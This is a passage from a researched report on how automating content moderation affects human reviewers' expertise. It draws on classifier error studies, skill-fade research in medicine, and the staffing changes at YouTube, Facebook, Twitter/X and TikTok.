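To find out what caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the word for a group in a sentence and compared the hate scores. Scores were higher for most minority groups than for the majority group, most consistently for LGBTQIA+ people. In one collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

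The services also missed hateful posts that didn't use a familiar name for their target. Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the mistakes. Depending on the service, 19–28% of the missed posts implied hate without stating it, and another 8–15% used indirect or unfamiliar names for the target group. A new insult is therefore doubly hard to catch, because the classifier recognises neither the insult nor the group it targets.

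Some of these mistakes came from where the researchers set the threshold. The services were often better at ranking posts than at deciding which ones to flag, so a customer could reduce the errors by choosing a better threshold. Most providers gave little guidance on choosing one. The results are also more than two years old, and Chance and Chang report that Perspective API is being phased out.

### Testing on a full day of Twitter

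Half of the posts in Hartmann's collections were hateful, but hate is rare on a real platform. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. An average of 0.29% were hateful across eight languages.

Even Amazon's good error rates on long comments would produce poor results when so few tweets are hateful. Out of 100,000 tweets, the service would catch about 267 of the 290 hateful ones but also flag nearly 7,500 harmless ones, so more than 96% of its flags would be wrong.

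Tonneau and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested classifiers on the tweets themselves. None combined high precision with high recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate, but only by flagging many harmless tweets. The test gave it no examples, and there are stronger models now. Even so, human labellers agreed only moderately about what counts as hate, which limits how well any model can score.

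The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A reviewer who read only the top 3,200 of 100,000 tweets would find about 145 hateful ones, or one in every 22. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using software to choose what human reviewers read and leaving the decisions to them. More reviewers would help too. Five months after that day, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

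Ranking finds familiar kinds of hate efficiently but is less suited to discovering new ones. The other half of the hateful tweets would be scattered among the 96,800 with lower scores, and a new code word is more likely to be there. A random sample, like those people at Pinterest label every day, has at least a small chance of including it.

### Did Meta's AI find new kinds of abuse?

In March 2026, Meta said that one of its newer automated systems was finding 5,000 attempts a day to trick users into giving away their login details, none of which any review team had caught before. This figure, like Meta's report of catching twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers did, comes from early tests, and Meta gave no details of the method.

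Stealing passwords and soliciting sex are old kinds of abuse, so the systems probably found more cases of kinds already known. If reviewers had been catching 300 out of 1,000 solicitations, a system that caught 600 would double that number without finding any new kind of abuse. It might do so partly by checking more posts than reviewers had time to read.

Some of the instances may still have involved new tactics. Meta describes an account takeover in which someone logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step could look harmless to a reviewer, but the system identified the combination as a threat. Meta's AI also detected a fake sports shop from its use of a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address. In a broader test, it cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Investigators look for connections like these too, but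 software can check far more accounts.

Meta could settle the question by sorting a sample of the 5,000 daily scams the way TikTok sorts videos, counting how many fit an existing description, how many are variants and how many are new. It hasn't published such a count.

Meta plans to give AI more of the work in areas where abusers constantly change their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. People will concentrate on the most serious decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled. The scam results are a good argument for this division of labour. But staff will then see fewer new tactics as they emerge, and red-teamers need that experience to know what to test.

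## How expertise disappears: lost practice, departures and fewer newcomers

A company that automates its reviewing can lose its knowledge of abuse in three ways. The specialists who stay get less practice, so their knowledge goes out of date, some of the people who know most leave, and there are fewer junior reviewers to promote. A layoff can remove knowledge in a day, while a shortage of recruits may take years to become noticeable because the existing specialists can carry on for a while without them.

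### People who supervise machines

Skill fade is the decline in a person's ability when a machine takes over a task and they stop practising it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this matters in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to automate their jobs, but left them with whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate. This usually meant watching the system and taking over when it failed.

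An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills like this get worse without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. She will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

Knowledge also depends on practice. People remember best what they use often, and operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought operators would gain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

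Supervising is also hard in itself, because even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a reviewer may approve a model's decisions without taking them in when nearly all of them are correct.

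Bainbridge allowed for an exception when alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of practice in their normal work. Operators of systems that rarely need help may need the most training. A reviewer who regularly gets difficult posts is therefore in a better position than one who waits months for the software to fail.

Her paper is mostly an argument from earlier research, and it gives no figure for how much skill people lose or how quickly. Some of the few direct measurements since then come from medicine.

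### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to this help performed without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

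Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 examinations without AI from the three months after it. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out the examinations in both periods. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

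The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the fall in detection rates may have had another cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The largest falls were at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, which could partly be chance.

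Examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% rate before AI was introduced, although this difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps the doctors had lost skill and AI made up for only half of the loss. But a change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

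Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) got a different result in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

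| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but adjusting for differences between the patients removed almost all of the improvement. The study therefore found no clear evidence that they had learned from the AI, or that either group had lost skill. It can't rule out a modest loss, however, because the results for the experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

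Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may search less carefully while they are used to having AI help, and recover after they stop using it. This could explain the difference between the two countries, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

A third study followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve anyway over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one by Budzyń and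 colleagues, who describe it as a source of hypotheses that still need proper trials.

### How reviewing posts differs

Platforms don't usually remove AI once they've adopted it, so reviewers are in a situation more like the Polish doctors' than the Norwegian doctors'. But the Polish doctors still performed every examination themselves. A reviewer whose employer automates a queue may no longer see those posts at all, and could lose more practice than any doctor in these studies did.

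Moderation knowledge can also go out of date while reviewers forget nothing. Sheng, the Nairobi slang, will have new insults next year, and a reviewer who spent that year away from it could miss them even if her judgment was intact. Colonoscopy studies can't measure this problem because adenomas look much the same from year to year, yet it could be more serious for platforms than forgetting.

Seeing only the cases that automation escalates may change a reviewer's sense of what is normal. Operators in the plants Bainbridge described sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A specialist who sees only escalated posts has no similar chance to get a feel for ordinary ones. Most of the popular posts that the Oversight Board checked used the monkey emoji harmlessly, but someone who saw only the racist posts might come to treat every use of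 it as an insult.

A decline in skill is also harder to detect in content reviewers than in doctors. A laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma, but the right answer for a satirical post may depend on the judgment of the same specialists whose skill is in doubt.

Much of the research on moderators' knowledge consists of interviews. Blackwell, Elswah, and Roberts and colleagues asked people about their work but didn't test the same reviewers before and after a platform automated it. Skill fade in moderation is therefore inferred from other professions, and the Polish figure of 6 points is not an estimate of how much skill moderators lose.

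A platform could measure fairly cheaply how much skill reviewers lose when they practise less. Pinterest already scores its reviewers against posts that specialists have labelled. A company could give 200 such posts to two groups of reviewers, automate most of one group's queue, and test both groups again every three months. Each test would need recent posts as well as old ones, because a reviewer might remember the old rules but not know current slang.

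### When experienced people leave

Departures are easier to see than skill fade. *The end of trust and safety?* (Moran et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 20 trust and safety professionals about the upheaval in their field. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) reports that these professionals came from gaming, marketplace and AI platforms, and that the background to the interviews was the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

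The interviewees described layoffs, reorganised teams and narrower responsibilities, and worried about how these changes would affect users' safety. Moran and colleagues concluded that the profession was losing the structures that support it. Career paths, shared norms and the field's place inside companies had all become unstable.

These people had also lost influence. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, quotes one interviewee's theory that companies were trying to "test the boundaries of how little moderation they can do". Another insisted that the work made money, because Coca-Cola wouldn't advertise next to a white supremacist post. Jackson doubts that this argument still persuades executives. He also points out that being able to detect hate speech doesn't help if the company's policy now allows it. A company with such a policy could keep all its specialists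 and still make little use of what they know.

Twenty interviews can show what professionals believed they were losing, but not how many decisions became worse. The knowledge that leaves with a person is also hard to list. If the FanBase staff who remembered extremists using its chat rooms had left, the rules on extremism would have stayed the same, but their replacements might have been less alert to extremists.

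In 2023 and 2024, Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety professionals, most of whom had been managers or directors at some point. Many said they stayed in the field because of their colleagues, which suggests that departures can lead to more departures. They also described much of their work as translating between groups such as lawyers, engineers and salespeople. A newcomer may be just as good at this but still has to find out whom to ask and earn their trust.

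Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* reports that rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies have made trust and safety careers more precarious. With fewer jobs to move to, people may stay longer, which slows the loss of expertise. But Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* describes staff who fear that they will lose their jobs if they criticise their employers, and that nobody else will hire them. Someone who is afraid to say publicly that a rule is failing may be just as reluctant to say so in a meeting.

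### Fewer reviewers to promote

A hypothetical platform has 10,000 reviewers and 500 specialists. Each year 100 reviewers (1%) become specialists and 100 specialists (20%) leave, so the number of specialists is stable. The company then cuts its reviewers by 90%, to 1,000. If it still promotes 1% of them, only 10 people a year become specialists.

In the first year 100 specialists leave and 10 join, so 410 remain. In the second year 82 leave and 10 join, so 338 remain. About 280 remain after three years and 197 after five. The number keeps falling towards 50, at which point 10 people would leave and 10 would join each year.

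This assumes that a fifth of the specialists leave every year, the company promotes the same share of reviewers as before, and it hires nobody from outside. It also doesn't account for how many specialists the company needs. With only 1,000 reviewers to train and supervise, it might manage with fewer than 500.

But specialists also cover different languages and subjects, and that work doesn't shrink with the number of reviewers. If the 500 were spread evenly over 50 languages, each language would have ten. After five years it would have about four. Eventually it would have one, with no colleague to consult about a difficult post.

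The company might not notice the problem for some time. After five years, about 164 of the 197 specialists would be people who had the job before the cut. The team would be smaller but unusually experienced, and its decisions might be excellent. But it would rely on people who had learned under the old system, as the automated plants Bainbridge described did.

Hiring from elsewhere greatly changes the result. If *N* new specialists join each year from any source, the number of specialists next year is 0.8 times this year's number plus *N*, and it eventually settles at 5*N*.

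| New specialists a year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280 | 197 | 98 | 50 |
| 50 | 378 | 332 | 277 | 250 |
| 75 | 439 | 416 | 388 | 375 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The company could add 50 specialists a year by hiring 40 outsiders on top of its 10 promotions, or by promoting 5% of its remaining reviewers instead of 1%. To keep its specialist staff at 500, it would need to hire 90 outsiders a year in addition to the 10 promotions. One company could probably find that many. Blackwell cites a professional association's estimate that more than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide, and recent layoffs have left some of them available to hire.

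Maintaining the number of specialists gets harder if every platform makes the same cut, because hiring a specialist from another company doesn't change the total. Ten platforms like the hypothetical one would have 5,000 specialists between them. If they recruited only from one another and from their own reviewers, that total would fall toward 500.

They could also recruit from other professions. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees included people who had studied social work, psychology, law and political science, and a few had worked in law enforcement or national security. Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) report in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* that veterans and people from military intelligence have a major presence on trust and safety teams. A former intelligence analyst may be better at tracing an influence operation than any promoted reviewer, but she would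 still have to learn where the platform's rules go wrong, and fewer reviewers would be there to teach her.

### How much was there to lose?

The invented platform probably exaggerates the danger because it recruits every specialist from its own reviewers. Of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees, 13 (28%) had been content moderators. If 28 of every 100 new specialists came from reviewing and 72 from outside, the same cut would reduce the 28 to about 3. The company would then gain 75 new specialists a year and still have 416 after five years. Shulruff and Menking found their interviewees through events and personal contacts, so the 28% is only a rough guide.

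Contracted reviewers may well be less likely to become specialists at the platform, because they work for another company, often in another country, and would have to change employers. Blackwell's participants also reported that high turnover made it hard to build shared knowledge. A reviewer who quits after a year takes her experience with her whether or not a language model replaces her. If a contractor site has never had anyone promoted, automating its work would not remove a source of specialists, but the platform would still lose what the reviewers knew about local language and new abuse.

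The consulting firm PwC makes a more positive argument for automation in its *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026), which is that it frees people for harder work. PwC expects routine review to shrink while edge cases, appeals, adversarial testing and oversight of AI models take up more of people's time. Companies could move the money they now spend on routine review into this work.

Automation can increase the time a company spends on hard cases even as it cuts staff. Suppose 10,000 reviewers spend 5% of their time on hard cases, the equivalent of 500 people working on them full-time. If software takes over the routine posts and the company keeps 1,000 reviewers for the hard ones, it cuts its reviewing workforce by 90% and doubles the time spent on hard cases. Those reviewers could spend ten minutes on a post that used to get 19 seconds, and they might become much better at the job.

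The company would need to keep the right 1,000 people, though. If it keeps its cheapest reviewers, or too few who know Kiswahili, the extra time won't help much with a Kenyan post. It could also keep only 300 reviewers and save the rest of the money, and hard cases would then get less human time than before. PwC calls its view of the future a hypothesis, and as a consultancy it has an interest in selling the transition. It also says the specialised skills companies will need are scarce.

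In medicine, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call a similar idea "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. When AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor may pay less attention to looking for them and more to exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. The Polish study is little help in testing this idea. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which would fit doctors missing mainly the less serious growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

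Reddit's volunteer moderators did more to correct and support members after delegating some of their work to software. But they chose the software themselves and kept control of their communities, while a contractor's employees usually have to do whatever work the client leaves them.

Bainbridge objected that "taking away the easy parts of his task" can make the difficult parts harder for the operator. Hard posts are often the most distressing, so a day without easy posts may also be too much for many reviewers. Reviewers have also traditionally learned on the easy posts. Someone who has judged thousands of ordinary quarrels in Sheng has a good idea of how friends insult each other, and she needs that knowledge to recognize a real threat phrased as a joke. A new recruit who starts with the threats would have to learn it some other way.

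## When human reviewers left suddenly: the 2020 pandemic and Twitter after 2022

A sudden loss of staff should be easier to study than a gradual loss of expertise, because much else changes over the years. YouTube and Facebook lost much of their human review in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept reviewers at home, and Twitter cut its staff sharply after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022.

### YouTube lets its software decide

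YouTube's software normally flags videos and sends many of them to human reviewers, who clear millions every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With far fewer reviewers, the company could either remove only what people still had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove videos that no reviewer had watched. It chose to use the software, knowing that some harmless videos would be removed too.

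YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Software first detected 95% of the videos removed in the second quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 (TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*). YouTube reinstated the video in 25% of appeals in the first quarter and 50% in the second, when it reinstated 161,000 videos.

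Appeals doubled, but removals nearly doubled too, so the increase in appeals is weak evidence of error. Appeals per 100 removals rose only from about 2.7 in the first quarter to 2.9 in the second. Appeals also succeeded more often, which is stronger evidence of error, and reinstated videos rose from roughly 0.7% of removals to 1.4%.

Neither 50% nor 1.4% is the software's error rate. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the share of removals that were wrong was probably well below half. But many people with a good case never appeal, and YouTube had given them less reason to by mostly ending strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos it removed without human review.

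YouTube also accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than in other areas so that it would catch more harmful videos. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Some of the videos it removed to protect children showed innocent dares and challenges. A stricter threshold for removal would have spared more of these but left more dangerous videos up, so the error rate reflects YouTube's priorities as well as the quality of its software.

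YouTube acknowledged that its systems were in some cases less accurate than people. It also needed people to train the software and check its work. As reviewers were able to return, the company assigned them to the areas where they would have the most impact. Because they had left for health reasons, their return doesn't by itself show that automation had failed.

### Facebook finds more hate speech and less self-harm

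Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020 and brought many of them back online over the following months. The table shows how many posts Facebook acted on, in millions. The figures for the first two quarters come mainly from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and those for the third come from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

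| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |

The absence of reviewers had little to do with the rise in hate speech removals, which Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed to better detection in English and the expansion of automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. Facebook's engineers had kept improving the software while the reviewers were away.

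Self-harm was different because, according to Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation. Their decisions also helped the software find identical and nearly identical copies. If the software would have found 20 copies of an image after a reviewer confirmed it, losing that one review means 21 fewer removals. This could help explain why Instagram's removals for self-harm fell by almost 80% in one quarter, although Facebook said it still dealt with the most harmful posts.

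The self-harm figures for Facebook itself are easier to misread. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that Facebook removed 5 million posts in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of that fall came too early for the pandemic to explain it. Even if Facebook had removed nothing in March, two months at the earlier rate would have produced about 3.3 million removals in the first quarter, not 1.7 million.

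Facebook also lost some of its ability to tell how well its moderation was working. When it couldn't offer appeals, users could only register that they disagreed, though the company reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts. It couldn't calculate the prevalence of nudity or of violent and graphic content. Its first published estimate of the prevalence of hate speech, 0.10–0.11% of views, was for the third quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company could tell whether 22.5 million removals meant that users had seen less hate speech.

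By the third quarter, both Instagram categories in the table were back to their earlier levels. Facebook still had fewer reviewers than usual but was giving them the most sensitive posts first, and its software had improved. Either change could have produced much of the recovery.

In 2020, the platforms were short of reviewers' working hours. The reviewers still knew how to recognize a disguised reference to suicide, and a few months away would hardly have erased that knowledge, so the episode provides very little evidence about skill fade. It also tested the classifiers and image matching of 2020, and a current language model might judge many of the same posts much better. But Instagram's recovery depended at least partly on having experienced people to call back.

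### Who left Twitter

Twitter's cuts were permanent and uneven. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to ask the company for staff numbers before and after the purchase. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) reports the company's answers.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
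| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

Most contracted reviewers, who made up the bulk of Twitter's moderation workforce, stayed at first. Most of the people who built the detection tools left, as did most of those who dealt with governments and outside groups. In Australia, Twitter had employed one trust and safety worker and three public policy staff, but by May 2023 it had no one in either role.

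The categories are inconsistent. Twitter reported 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region but more than 2,000 moderators there, so it evidently left most moderators out of the regional total. eSafety also found that the company had not fully complied with its request, although Twitter later supplied some of the missing information. The percentages within each row are probably more reliable than any sum across the rows.

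In December 2022 Twitter also disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of external advisers, and didn't replace it. It had no formal contact with any Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander organisation during the 16 months that eSafety asked about, most of which came before the purchase. The day before the purchase, Twitter already had nobody who worked only on hateful conduct, so the new owner can't have cut that role.

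After Twitter's purchase, its median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The delay for messages mattered more because Twitter used no software to detect hate in them and relied entirely on user reports. But the workload had also grown, with Australian reports of hateful conduct rising from about 3,100 to 3,800 a day. Twitter judged fewer than 1% of these reports to involve a breach of its rules both before and after the purchase, and eSafety saw no significant difference in how Twitter treated them.

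### How much hate speech increased

The best-known early figure comes from Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues' *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), which studied people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. It found that hate speech in their tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase. Blackwell cites this as a change across the platform, but the overall increase could have been much smaller.

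In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) followed English-language posts for longer, from January 2022 to June 2023. They collected posts containing slurs from a list, mostly during five random five-minute periods a day. They then used Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, to discard posts that were probably not abusive, and a separate score to discard sexually explicit ones. In a manual check, 44 of 100 posts were clearly harmful before filtering and 91 of 100 after. The mistakes included posts by people condemning or reclaiming a slur.

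By this measure, hateful posts on the platform rose about 50%, from an average of 2,179 a week before the purchase to 3,246 after it. A comparison sample of posts containing common words such as "thing" grew by only 8%. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42% and posts with homophobic slurs by about 30%, while posts with transphobic slurs more than tripled.

These weekly totals are tiny for a platform of Twitter's size. The researchers scaled them up from a sample of about 3,000 posts, and their method finds only open abuse that uses familiar slurs. It would have missed abuse that used a monkey emoji or a new code word, which experienced staff are supposed to notice. The study is therefore better evidence about obvious hate than about the loss of expertise.

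Musk said in December 2022 that people were seeing less hate speech. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes as a substitute. Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, mostly because there were more of these posts. The average hateful post got 2.7 likes, up from 2.4. Twitter told eSafety that posts it had labelled as hateful got 81% less reach than ordinary ones. Both results could be correct if many hateful posts were never labelled.

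### Why the increase is hard to blame on the cuts

Hate speech began to rise shortly before the purchase, while the old staff were still there. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser moderation because Musk had promised it. An American election soon afterwards probably added to the increase.

The new owner also changed the rules that staff enforced. In April 2023 the company deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, so even a fully staffed team would then have removed fewer transphobic posts. That same month, a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman set off a boycott and a large spike in hate speech. Leaving out the worst week reduces the overall increase only from 50% to 44%, but doing so doesn't separate the effect of the policy change from that of the rest of the controversy.

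Twitter had also let banned users return. In Australia, it reinstated 6,103 accounts, including 194 it had suspended for hateful conduct, and gave none of the reinstated accounts extra scrutiny. Meanwhile, other users left for competing services. These changes alone could make a platform more hateful, even if the same reviewers kept applying the same rules just as well.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025), researchers commenting on the study drew different lessons from it. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist, thought it supported the case for keeping moderation staff. Amalia Álvarez Benjumea, who studies social norms and institutions, objected that the study had no proper comparison group. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist, pointed to research in which toxicity followed similar patterns across platforms, whatever their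 policies.

Álvarez Benjumea's objection is the most serious. If researchers had counted the same slurs on another large platform over the same months, they could have allowed for the election and the beer advertisement. But they would still have measured only the effect of the whole takeover. To isolate the effect of losing staff, they would need a platform that lost its specialists but kept the same owner, rules and account bans. Gayo Avello added that Twitter has since ended academic access to its data, which makes another study of this kind practically impossible.

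Moderation was not thorough before Musk arrived either. Tonneau and colleagues identified hateful tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that 80% were still online five months later. The old team had therefore left those tweets up for a month before the sale.

### Moderation at X since the cuts

Musk renamed Twitter X in July 2023. European law requires the company to publish information about its moderators. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September, probably of 2024, gives a worldwide total of 1,275, which is 46% fewer than in May 2023 if both figures count the same kinds of worker. The contracted workforce that remained after the first months must therefore have shrunk later.

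The same report suggests that X was still bringing new people into the work. It lists 422 moderators who had been in their role for less than a year, about a third of the total. With the overall number so much lower, this looks more like turnover than rebuilding. If the report does cover 2024, more than half of the moderators had already been in their role when Musk took over, so plenty of individual experience survived. (The figures for years in the role add up to 1,329 rather than 1,275, so these shares are approximate.)

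X's moderators didn't have experience in every language. Of the 1,275 moderators, 1,117 worked primarily in English, 15 in Spanish and one in Italian. X listed no moderators with professional proficiency in Dutch, yet reviewers removed 9,764 posts in the Netherlands for violent speech after users reported them. Some of those posts were no doubt in English, and reviewers may have used machine translation for others. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* estimates that about 16 million of X's users in the European Union had no moderator for their national language.

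X says that its reviewers escalate difficult legal questions to specialists, discuss recent cases together and receive training on new rules from the staff who wrote them. It says that people also check a sample of an automated tool's decisions before the company launches it. According to X, its investment in technology is steadily reducing the need for users to report terrorist content and child sexual exploitation. Its *TERREG Report 2025* says that technology flags the vast majority of accounts the company suspends for ties to violent groups.

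However, the model that detects abuse learns from violations the company has found in the past, and X trains its models partly on moderators' decisions. X has about half as many moderators to supply new examples, and it had already lost most of the engineers who could train models on those examples.

X relies heavily on software to enforce its rule on hateful conduct. In Germany, software attached 38,046 labels that limited how many people saw a hateful post, and reviewers attached 14,798. Reviewers removed only 428 posts for hateful conduct there after user reports. X had mainly switched to a milder penalty, so counting only removals could make it look as if X had almost stopped enforcing the rule.

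Appeals give a rough idea of how well this works. When users in the European Union appealed, X reversed 46% of its reach limits and 9% of its ordinary actions against posts. The 46% is close to YouTube's 50% in 2020, but automation doesn't fully explain it, because in several languages users also won most of their appeals against labels that human reviewers had applied for abuse and harassment.

X's summary of its results is more favourable. Digiday reports that in the first half of 2024 the company suspended about 5.3 million accounts and removed or labelled 10.7 million posts. X reported that 0.0123% of posts broke its rules. It calculated this rate by dividing the posts it had acted on by all posts, so the more violations it missed, the lower the rate would be.

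A more recent outside study, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), tested how X handled anti-Muslim posts and found that X enforced its own policies inconsistently. The smaller review staff may also have less to review, since X's European audience has declined again, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to lose EU users* (2026).

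### An absence and a departure

Facebook was short of reviewers in 2020 but still had its engineers. Twitter kept most of its reviewers in its first months under Musk but lost most of its engineers, so it is a poor test of what happens when software replaces human review, although people often cite it as one. It is better evidence of what happens when a company loses the people who maintain the software and connect it to the rules, but Twitter also changed its policies and reinstated accounts, which makes even that effect hard to isolate.

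The loss was also easier for Facebook to undo than for Twitter. Facebook's reviewers could return to the same queues, with the same colleagues to ask, and Instagram's removals for self-harm recovered within a quarter. Twitter would have had to hire 224 engineers just to replace the ones it had lost by May 2023. New engineers could read the code, but they might not know why a threshold was set so high in one language, or which outside group had warned about a particular insult. Nobody has measured how much of that knowledge Twitter lost.

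A company that plans to replace its reviewers, as TikTok and Meta have done, can avoid some of this by testing a model before anyone leaves, moving people gradually and keeping the specialists it needs. YouTube and Facebook had no time for this in 2020, and Twitter cut most of its trust and safety engineers within seven months.

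## Planned replacement of reviewers at TikTok and Meta

TikTok began replacing reviewers by cutting its own moderation staff. Meta first automated the reviews its new products had to pass before launch, then moved to replace the contractors who review posts.

### TikTok cuts its in-house teams

In October 2024, TikTok put moderation jobs in Britain at risk and told about 500 employees in Malaysia, most of them moderators, that they were redundant. TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) suggests that the company was shrinking its in-house teams worldwide. (TBIJ is the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom.)

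TikTok could save money by moving moderation jobs abroad, even without better software. In 2022, some of its outsourced moderators in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, while British moderators earned about £2,000. At those rates, moving a job from London to Bogotá would cut the wage by almost 90%.

Staff in Singapore and Indonesia lost their jobs in February 2025. In Germany, 50 of TikTok's nearly 150 moderators threatened to strike that year over planned layoffs.

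The longest dispute has been in London. The legal campaign group Foxglove says TikTok promised in June 2025 to hire hundreds more moderators. Staff were due to vote on union representation on 29 August. The Independent reports that TikTok told them on 22 August it planned to cut hundreds of jobs. The plan put more than 400 trust and safety jobs at risk. TikTok said it wanted to concentrate the work in fewer places and use AI more.

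Unions and campaigners called this union-busting. Workers began legal action, announced in Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, and asked an employment tribunal to restore their jobs. Four former workers then brought a second case, described in Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*. They allege that TikTok made them redundant for activities such as wearing union merchandise and sharing union messages at work.

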